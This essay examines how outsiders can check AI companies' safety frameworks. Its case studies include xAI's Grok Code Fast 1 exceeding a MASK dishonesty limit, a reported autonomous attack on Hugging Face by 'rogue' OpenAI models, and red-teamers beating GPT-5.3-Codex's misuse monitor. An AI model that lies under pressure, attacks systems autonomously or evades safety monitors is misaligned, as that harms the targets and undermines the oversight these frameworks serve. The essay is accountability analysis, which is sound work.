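> If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached the High threshold for biology, its head of safety will withhold the model from everyone outside the company until an independent laboratory has tried 3,000 times to get past the safeguards without obtaining usable help. The board's safety committee will choose the laboratory. OpenAI will publish the laboratory's report, without details that would help an attacker, at least seven days before release. Only the committee may grant an exception, and it must publish its reasons before the release.

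An outsider could catch OpenAI breaking this commitment if the report never appeared, if it appeared two days before the release, or if it recorded a successful attack and the committee had published no exception. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all 3,000 would fail only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. That assumes the laboratory attacks the model much as a real attacker would. A patient attacker could also try more than 3,000 times, so the standard might be too weak even if OpenAI met it.

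The rewritten trigger also covers ambiguous tests. In its framework, Amazon promises that the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold. Amazon assigns the duty to a team and uses "will", but inconclusive evaluations would not trigger the duty, and "appropriate" has the same problem as "sufficiently". OpenAI used a more cautious test in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it "cannot rule out" such capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model.

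### Which document the promise is in

Some companies now publish two frameworks. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework alongside its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current law.

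The split could determine which broken promises a company can be fined for. Under Senate Bill 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Breaking a promise made only in the company's other document may carry no such penalty. The fine also gives companies a reason to write the legally binding document as loosely as the law allows.

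Whether a statement is a commitment can also depend on the chapter it appears in. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate chapters for recommendations to the whole industry, the company's own roadmap and its reports on risk. A reader who overlooks these divisions could mistake a recommendation to the industry for a promise by Anthropic.

The roadmap contains goals that Anthropic can complete, but outsiders can check some more fully than others. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its change log that it had met two of them by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how new data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can't read the internal report, and launching a project is much easier than getting a result from it. Anthropic did then replace the research goal with more detailed ones. Later that month,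 it properly filled in one of the seven parts by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

### Twelve frameworks graded

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, and up to 100% if it covered the subject in exemplary detail. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks; analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable; treating them with safeguards; and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

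Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
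| Treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues call analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension because even the best provisions combined score only 39%. Identification has a slightly lower median, but the one-point gap means little because the graders had to choose between steps such as 10%, 25% and 50%. Governance scores highest when the best provisions are combined, though treatment has a marginally higher median.

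The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the study calls aspirational. Three of its authors had helped write the risk management framework that the criteria come from. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, with its framework, which came third. These are reasons to check the grades, and readers can do so because the study publishes its quotations and reasoning for all 780. The Anthropic score is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

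Stelling and colleagues' more durable conclusion is that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for a decision to pause development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The study's example of a clear limit is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage, but companies tend to write "severe" or "acceptable" instead. The graders gave "may" fewer points than "will", so the low totals partly reflect the vague wording and are not separate evidence of it.

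METR tallied what the same twelve companies' frameworks contain without grading it, and the companies look much better in its tallies. It found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave seven companies 0% for internal audit. METR also credits xAI with capability thresholds, but xAI says it "may utilize" them.

METR is more useful for seeing what the companies agree on. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe how they protect model weights. The dangers they mention most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only seven discuss how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. The other five's omission matters because a company that doesn't draw out those abilities may never discover that its model has crossed a threshold.

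Companies that cover the same danger can set such different triggers that the same model could easily meet one company's and not another's. For biology, OpenAI asks whether a model would help novices, whereas Google DeepMind asks whether it would add to expected harm "at severe scale" in certain reference scenarios. Microsoft divides the danger into four levels according to the skill of the person the model helps and the novelty of the weapon.

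### What studies of language can add

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how companies write about safety in general, not just in formal frameworks. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", and collected 25 documents from each company. Two of the researchers developed a list of recurring themes and ways of arguing, and one then applied it to all 75 documents.

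They distinguish responsibility, a forward-looking duty to take care, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies wrote freely about responsibility and assigned it widely. Google, for instance, wrote that getting AI right "requires a collective effort", and its prohibited-use rules give users part of the work. The companies were much less clear about who would face consequences after a harm, and a duty that everyone shares does not fill in the first of the seven parts.

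De and colleagues also show how companies make some remedies look more reasonable than others. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law. OpenAI wrote that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, which makes gradual release look like part of the safety work. Anthropic compared AI evaluations to the monitoring of nuclear plants and the flight tests of aircraft. The comparison makes the evaluations sound rigorous, but a regulator can ground an aircraft or close a plant, while AI companies mostly judge their own results.

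Critics sometimes read more into a document than its text supports. Google wrote that leaving companies alone to set standards for certain contentious uses would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues argue that by treating these cases as exceptions, Google strengthened its authority over everything else. That's possible, but Google also plainly concedes in the passage that companies should not decide alone. If both resisting regulation and asking for it count as building authority, it is hard to think of anything a company could write that would count against the theory.

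Wilfley and colleagues tracked OpenAI's vocabulary over almost ten years. They counted words, used software to group related phrases, and then read the documents that mentioned ethics. They found that OpenAI changed how it used "safety" as well as how often. In 2019 the word often referred to Safety Gym, a research tool. Phrases such as "safety incident" appeared between 2020 and 2022, and by 2023 and 2024 "safety" appeared with mentions of risk and the names of committees. "Alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, was almost absent before 2019 and reached 57 mentions in 2022.

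Of 180 OpenAI research publications, 31 (17%) mention ethics, compared with 4% of the company's web articles. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic readers and outside co-authors contribute to the difference. Length probably explains some of it too, since a long paper is more likely than a short news post to use any given word at least once.

Studies like these can show whom a company presents as responsible and which remedies it makes seem sensible. They can't show what its executives intended or what its staff did. A company with evasive web pages could have good internal procedures, or the reverse.

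### Which vagueness is excusable

Companies have a serious argument for loose wording. Nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks well, and a number that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's. Microsoft gives roughly this reason for describing its thresholds in words, saying that this offers "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing. Stelling and colleagues also report a concern that rigid rules can distort the assessment. For example, staff who know that a certain score will halt their project have a reason to design a test on which the model will score low.

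*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, offers a different defence. Assessing Anthropic's decision to loosen its policy in February 2026, GovAI thought that honesty about constraints was, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. This is a good argument for withdrawing a promise openly, but it does little to justify a phrase like "may consider", which lets a company appear to make a promise without being held to it.

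Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework can help a company learn or let outsiders hold it to account. Loose wording suits learning, and they found that current frameworks serve that purpose better than accountability. Lawmakers in California and the EU, however, are already relying on the frameworks for accountability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's new policy was designed mainly for flexibility, and he paid less attention than usual to its exact wording. If he is right, readers will learn more from Anthropic's decisions than from a close reading of the policy.

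The immaturity of the science is a good excuse for vagueness about how to prevent people from losing control of an AI system. The median score for safeguards against this was 6%, and no company has a proven method it could commit to. Immaturity is also a reasonable excuse for not putting a number on "meaningful" help to a novice. It is a weaker excuse for vagueness about protecting model weights from theft, because companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. The best provisions combined scored 74% on that protection, against 40% for safeguards on released models.

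A company can also leave a number open but promise to choose it before the results come in. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar requirement for certain more dangerous models. Anthropic had to specify what evidence would show that a released model was operating within the accepted range of risk before seeing how the model behaved. It could choose different evidence for each model.

Scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a company for failing to say who signs off on a release, when it will publish the test results, or whether outside testers may publish theirs. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, although they could do so without any advance in the science.

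## Check what happened when a rule stood in the way of a release

Companies can easily keep many of their safety rules because the rules don't conflict with anything they want to do. A rule gets a real test only when keeping it would delay or prevent a release. Counting kept promises can hide this, because a company that keeps nineteen convenient ones and breaks the one that would have delayed a launch has still kept 95% of them. The grades from Stelling and colleagues measure only what a company wrote, so they can't show whether it kept a rule that stood in the way of a release.

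Some evidence from inside Anthropic supports the worry that a strict rule can distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, says the policy's older version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, an outsider should check how a company measured its model as well as whether the result was under the limit.

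### Working from the release date

1. **Find the version of the rule in force on the release date.** xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, covered only future models that were not yet in development. The version from August applied a numerical limit to deployment in general. xAI has since issued versions dated December 2025 and June 2026, so a reader can't assume that the August limit covers its newest models.
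2. **Find the measurement.** It is usually in the system card. Keep a copy, because companies correct them: xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) carries the date 12 August, and xAI changed some of its results five days later. Check what the number counts and which setting of the model it describes.
3. **Establish whether the model crossed the threshold.** Check whether the rule already applies when the company can't rule this out, or only once it has proof.
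4. **See what the company did before release.** It may have waited, added a safeguard, restricted access or gone ahead.
5. **Read the company's explanation, then look for it in the rule.** An exception that the company wrote down beforehand deserves much more weight than one that first appears with the release.

The outcome is a breach if the company's own figures show that it crossed its limit and released the model without meeting the rule's conditions. It is a disputed reading if both sides accept the facts but disagree about what the rule required. The company has narrowed the rule's scope if it says that the rule, or the need for new tests, does not apply to this release. Disclosure is late if the company publishes the evidence only after people have started using the model.

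### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a criterion for deployment (xAI, 2025). MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answers when it is asked neutrally with its answers when it is pressured to lie. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, which xAI defines as the share of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them.

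xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The framework has no exception for coding models. Earlier in the same card, xAI wrote that people could use the model for general-purpose chat, and gave this as its reason for running the test. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, which acts on files and programs, than with a chatbot.

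xAI had a somewhat better argument in the model's weakness. Grok Code Fast 1 scored below the company's main model, Grok 4, on every test of dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and a weak model that lies can presumably do less damage. But the limit does not depend on how capable the model is. As the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* observes, xAI never directly acknowledged that it had gone over. The one passage that might excuse it is the framework's description of its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize". If that makes the limit optional, xAI broke no commitment because it had not made one. Otherwise this is a breach, and the clearest of the four cases.

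Gallagher reports that xAI then released Grok 4.1 Thinking with "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". "Honesty" is probably a slip for "dishonesty", because xAI's cards for other models report lying, and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines the measure as "the rate at which the model lies". On that reading the model passed, but only just. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move the score by three points in either direction. If Gallagher did mean honesty, the model could have failed, because an honesty rate of 49% leaves room for a dishonesty rate of up to 51%.

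xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) describes another model, which can skip its reasoning step to answer faster. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives the model's dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning and 63% without. The model therefore met the limit only with reasoning, and xAI had not specified which mode counts.

### OpenAI and "in conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of its hacking tests. Nobody disputes that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework applied, since OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for developers links the model to it.

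In that framework, OpenAI lists the risks and safeguards for each threshold in separate columns of a table. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protection against misuse by customers. It separately includes protection against misalignment, meaning a model that itself deceives people or undermines their controls, for "large-scale internal deployment". For this threshold, autonomy appears only in the risks column, where OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its safeguards could be especially dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

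The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the misalignment safeguards. The two positions below come from the system card and Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

| Point in dispute | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | A High rating in cybersecurity | A High rating together with long-range autonomy |
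| The wording | OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release | It is "ambiguous", and the system card explains the intended meaning |
| Whether the model has long-range autonomy | OpenAI can't show that it lacks it, and a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks of autonomous work | It did not show it on substitute tests, and internal experts agreed |
| Whether OpenAI complied | No, because the required safeguards were missing | Yes, because the rule did not require them here |

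OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The table describes the risk that the safeguards address as involving autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a misalignment report as a potential response to a model that has long-range autonomy and is also rated High in some category. For cybersecurity, that provision would be largely redundant if a High rating alone were enough to require the safeguards.

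Another passage supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate. So it could have written the report, argued there that the model lacked autonomy, and had its Safety Advisory Group review the argument. The same argument does not seem to excuse it from writing the report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review from before the dispute, also says that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project seems to have the better reading, but the text is less clear than some critics claimed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, for example, said it did not look ambiguous to him.

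OpenAI also handled two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but for autonomy it relied on the fact that the model had not demonstrated the ability, while admitting that it had no robust test. The other evidence in the card is mixed. US government testers saw the model continue to make progress on hacking tasks after tens of hours, but it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report because the monitoring was not in real time.

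The disputed safeguards concern use inside OpenAI, so the date to check is when large-scale internal use began, rather than the public launch. OpenAI did not give that date in the card. The Midas Project also says that the omission broke California's Senate Bill 53, which OpenAI denies.

The safeguards against misuse got less attention, although the launch did depend on them. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor that blocks dangerous requests, and found six methods that worked on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a method that succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI concluded that the risk was "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected to detect and ban people who got through. The rule leaves that judgement to OpenAI, so these results don't make the release a breach.

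### Google's missing evaluations

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult problems. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises evaluations in its Frontier Safety Framework when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

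The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which it said showed that Deep Think was fit for release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, so that people used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous one.

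The inference is plausible but rests on timing. It may not matter much, because the promise as Gallagher quotes it depends on performance, whichever model is underneath. A jump of 53 points looks material, although it would be fairer to compare Deep Think with its previous version than with Gemini 3 Pro. Google's first answer therefore narrows what the rule covers without addressing the performance gain that triggers it. The second answer would be good if the additional evaluations covered the dangers in the framework and Google finished them before the launch. In the replies that Gallagher reports, Google gave neither dates nor results.

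Google had been slow with a safety report the year before. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and had published no model card by 9 April (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Under the 2023 White House commitments, Google had promised a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google's own claim that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" is the best evidence that this release qualified.

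A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". Google published the card later. The passages of the commitments that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline, so Google could say that it had kept its word. But the report was meant to help people decide where they could safely use the model, and they didn't have one for the model's first weeks on the market. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool.

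### What would change the classification

| Case | Outcome on present evidence | Evidence that would make it more serious | Evidence that would make it less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Breach | Records of staff pointing out the limit before the release, and managers overruling them | A written exception for coding models that predates the release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reading | Internal documents from before the launch that treat a High cybersecurity rating as enough, which would make it a breach | Documents of the same age that also require long-range autonomy |
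| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Narrowed scope | Proof that Google ran no new tests for dangerous capabilities before 12 February, which would make it a breach | Dated results from before the launch, which would leave only late disclosure |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late disclosure | Test records showing that Google finished essential safety tests after the launch, which would break its promise to test first | An agreed deadline that Google met |

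The companies hold most of this evidence. An outsider can usually tell that something looks wrong, but often can't show that a company broke its rule.

### The Watchtower and its limits

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. It includes the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1. The dashboard is a good place to find cases, because companies rarely announce that they have departed from a rule.

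It can't show how often companies keep their rules, though. Gallagher concludes from its cases that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. To support that as a general claim, someone would have to count the launches that companies delayed to follow a rule, which a list of violations leaves out. Outsiders also wouldn't see many of these delays, since a company need not announce that it had planned an earlier launch.

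The Midas Project is a campaigning group, so its interpretations need checking against the documents. In a press release about the promises companies made in Seoul, The Midas Project (2025) called on governments and civil society to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep. Gallagher writes that xAI justified Grok Code Fast 1 by saying the threshold did not apply to it, but xAI did not mention the threshold in the card, which is arguably worse. News reports can also mislead. Fortune changed the headline of Nolan's story on GPT-5.3-Codex the day it appeared, to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

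### Two tests of OpenAI's rules since July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July revived the argument about autonomy. The OpenAI models involved reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). That would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower reading of its rule. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI might reply that a hacking test is not "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework leaves rather open.

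Johnston also thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest threshold, at which OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston conceded that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. But a model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, however severe the flaws are. The questions would then be whether Hugging Face was hardened and whether the attack was novel. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it considered the threshold crossed, so Johnston's reading remains disputed.

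In August OpenAI did accept a delay. It determined on 7 August that Astra, a separate model it had not yet released, might have Critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

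These are real sacrifices, if OpenAI's account is accurate. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule. The framework calls for a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, but some Astra training continued. OpenAI could argue that Astra was only possibly Critical, or that its new security requirements specified those safeguards. It made neither argument in the announcement, and wrote instead that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

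The attack had also given OpenAI urgent reasons to secure its systems, whatever its framework required. The August pause is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay after a serious incident, but weaker evidence that a threshold alone would make it wait. A delay would be stronger evidence of the rule's effect if a test result had triggered it without any public embarrassment, and if the company had published both the result and the launch date it gave up.

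## Judge commitments that were revised or dropped

When a safety rule stands in the way of a release, a company can change the rule instead of breaking it. If it does so early enough, it violates nothing, and a list of violations may not show the change. Some changes are sensible, because companies wrote these rules for systems nobody had built yet, and a few of the rules worked badly. An outsider has to ask whether a company changed a promise because it learned something or because keeping the promise had become expensive, though both reasons can apply to the same change.

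Five questions help to separate them:

1. Did the company announce the change and explain it? It should name the promise it removed, because a company can describe a new document at length without mentioning what it took out.
2. Was the old rule about to apply? A company that loosens a rule shortly before it would bite has an obvious motive.
3. Did the company put something equally protective in its place? A report about a danger is useful, but it doesn't replace a promise to stay away from the danger.
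4. Who approved the change? Approval means more from someone who could have refused and who doesn't profit from the release.
5. Had the company said that the promise could change? It should have said so about as prominently as it made the promise, and said under what conditions.

A company that is learning should also sometimes find that a rule was too weak. Anthropic's record includes some such cases. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in March 2025 it added another for models that could help state weapons programmes.

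Even a small revision can count both for and against a company. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one produced rushed tests. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a lapse that outsiders would probably never have noticed, but it also doubled the time allowed after missing the deadline by three days.

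Some promises lapse without being revised, so there is no new version to compare with the original. Critics say this happened to OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment safety team.

### Put the two versions side by side

Software that highlights changed words works well for small updates. It is nearly useless for a complete rewrite, where almost every sentence is new. For a rewrite, the reader has to match duties:

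- List every duty in the old version, including those in footnotes and appendices, and look for its counterpart in the new one.
- For each pair, compare who must act, the verb, the trigger and the exceptions. "We will" may have become "a developer should".
- List the duties that appear only in the new version.
- Read the company's own summary last, and mark what it leaves out.

It is best to compare each version with the one before it. Comparing only the first and latest versions shows how far a company has moved, but not when or what was happening at the time.

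A revision can loosen one part of a threshold and tighten another, so the whole sentence matters. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was a model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026. In version 3.4, from July, the threshold is a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. This seems harder for a model to meet, which loosens the threshold. But the revision also tightened it by lowering the harm in question from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse.

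The date matters too. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies by a group that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Anyone checking Anthropic's assessment of that model should test it against both wordings.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published version 1.0 of the policy, which defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards. In March 2025 it still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

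Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general promise. Anthropic instead split its old duties into plans it will carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it lags behind them | Narrowed |
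| Paying for a pause | Plan finances so that the company can afford one | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Rivals' dangerous models | Do not lower the safeguards that Anthropic's own models need | May form part of the case for going ahead; if they matter a great deal, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve | Reversed, with a new approval step |
| Public account of risk | Share test results where possible | Publish an overall assessment every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company | Strengthened |
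| Outside review of risk assessments | Not among the procedural commitments | Required for extremely capable models if the public report is heavily redacted | Added, narrowly |
| Loosening the policy | Mostly small updates expected; "substantial loosening" envisaged in an extreme emergency | Board approves changes after consulting the Trust | Limit dropped |

The two remaining reasons to delay don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. They also reverse the effect of uncertainty. In 2023 Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, so that it would stop before a model became dangerous. Under version 3.0 it has to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that no rival is close behind or "strong evidence" that all of them are careful, so it has no duty to wait when the evidence is unclear.

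**Was it announced and explained?** It mostly was. Anthropic published a long account of what had worked and what hadn't, and admitted that the policy had failed to produce agreement about when AI becomes dangerous. But the word "pause" does not appear in that announcement. Anthropic also promises in version 3.0 to record the differences between versions in the policy's change log. The log's entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, one calling it a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to the announcement. The entry for version 2.0 described eleven changes under separate headings.

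**Was the rule about to apply?** It was getting close. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said such judgements were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and, as GovAI points out, the duty to write a case showing how it had dealt with the risks of a model at that level. That duty wouldn't have stopped a launch by itself, and Anthropic had just published a similar report on Opus 4.6. The thresholds that could have forced a pause were further off. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post defending the change, Holden Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years.

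Two earlier revisions also came shortly before a rule took effect. Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025. It had promised to define the tests for the fourth level before training a model that needed the third, but it withdrew that promise on 31 March. On 14 May it narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In the change log, Anthropic explained that the dangers at this level did not warrant protection against them. Karnofsky gives another reason for not trying to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model, which is that it would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be right, but Anthropic included only the first in the policy.

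**Did something equally protective replace it?** Nothing as protective replaced it for the danger the pledge addressed, which was that Anthropic would build or release a model it could not make safe. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The Risk Reports are better. Anthropic must say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are as risky. If it goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must also describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, as GovAI stresses.

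These duties would help outsiders recognise a dangerous decision, but the chief executive and another company officer still decide whether the assessment is good enough. GovAI expects a report admitting unacceptable risk to cause much less outcry than a broken promise to pause. That seems right, because journalists and politicians can understand a broken promise without reading a technical report.

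**Who approved it?** As it did in 2023, the policy requires the board to approve changes after consultation with the Trust. The Trust could not veto the change under this rule, and no outsider had a vote.

**Had Anthropic said the promise could change?** It had, but quietly and on narrower terms than it later used. Karnofsky says Anthropic always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a generous reading of version 1.0, where the emergency clause concerns "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. According to GovAI, Anthropic widened the clause in version 2.0, thirteen months later, to cover any developer about to pass a threshold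 without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic advertised its promise to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government proposal, the company says that it is adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause is perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky agrees that people easily got this impression and says that Anthropic is responsible for it.

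Based on these answers, version 3.0 weakens the policy's restraints but substantially improves disclosure. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the policy before it had a finished model that the old rule would have blocked, because waiting until then would have given people a stronger reason to doubt its motives.

### Karnofsky's reasons and Kaplan's

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change since February 2025. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so his defence of the company isn't independent. His admissions that embarrass the company deserve more weight than his defence of it.

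Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked when it set a target that was hard but reachable. Anthropic had promised to make its models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. This required many teams to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and the public promise gave them a reason to. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would have achieved less without it.

By contrast, the next level seemed to require protecting models from theft by governments, which he thought impossible in the time available without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. The security goals no longer felt urgent, because nobody could see how to reach them. Staff also knew that declaring a model over the threshold could greatly damage the company, which created the pressure he described to find it under.

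Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered this zone for biological risk in May 2025. More than nine months later, after helping to run a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concludes that a company that paused in this zone would appear to be raising a false alarm.

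This is good evidence that the old thresholds were badly designed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the consequence of crossing them. The pressure arose because the people judging the model worked for the company that would suffer if it crossed a threshold. Anthropic could have kept some duty to delay and let outsiders decide whether the model had crossed one. Karnofsky objects that few organisations have the skill and independence to review such sensitive material, and that Anthropic would have little recourse against an unfair reviewer. Those difficulties are real, but removing the consequence also makes an honest assessment matter less.

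Gallagher reports a simpler reason from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic likewise describes the version 3.0 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total danger depends on what all developers do.

Karnofsky's account does not fit this well. He says the revision was mainly about design flaws, and he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. A promise to stop when the others stop might help if all the companies would rather slow down together, but only a government could hold back companies that want to race regardless.

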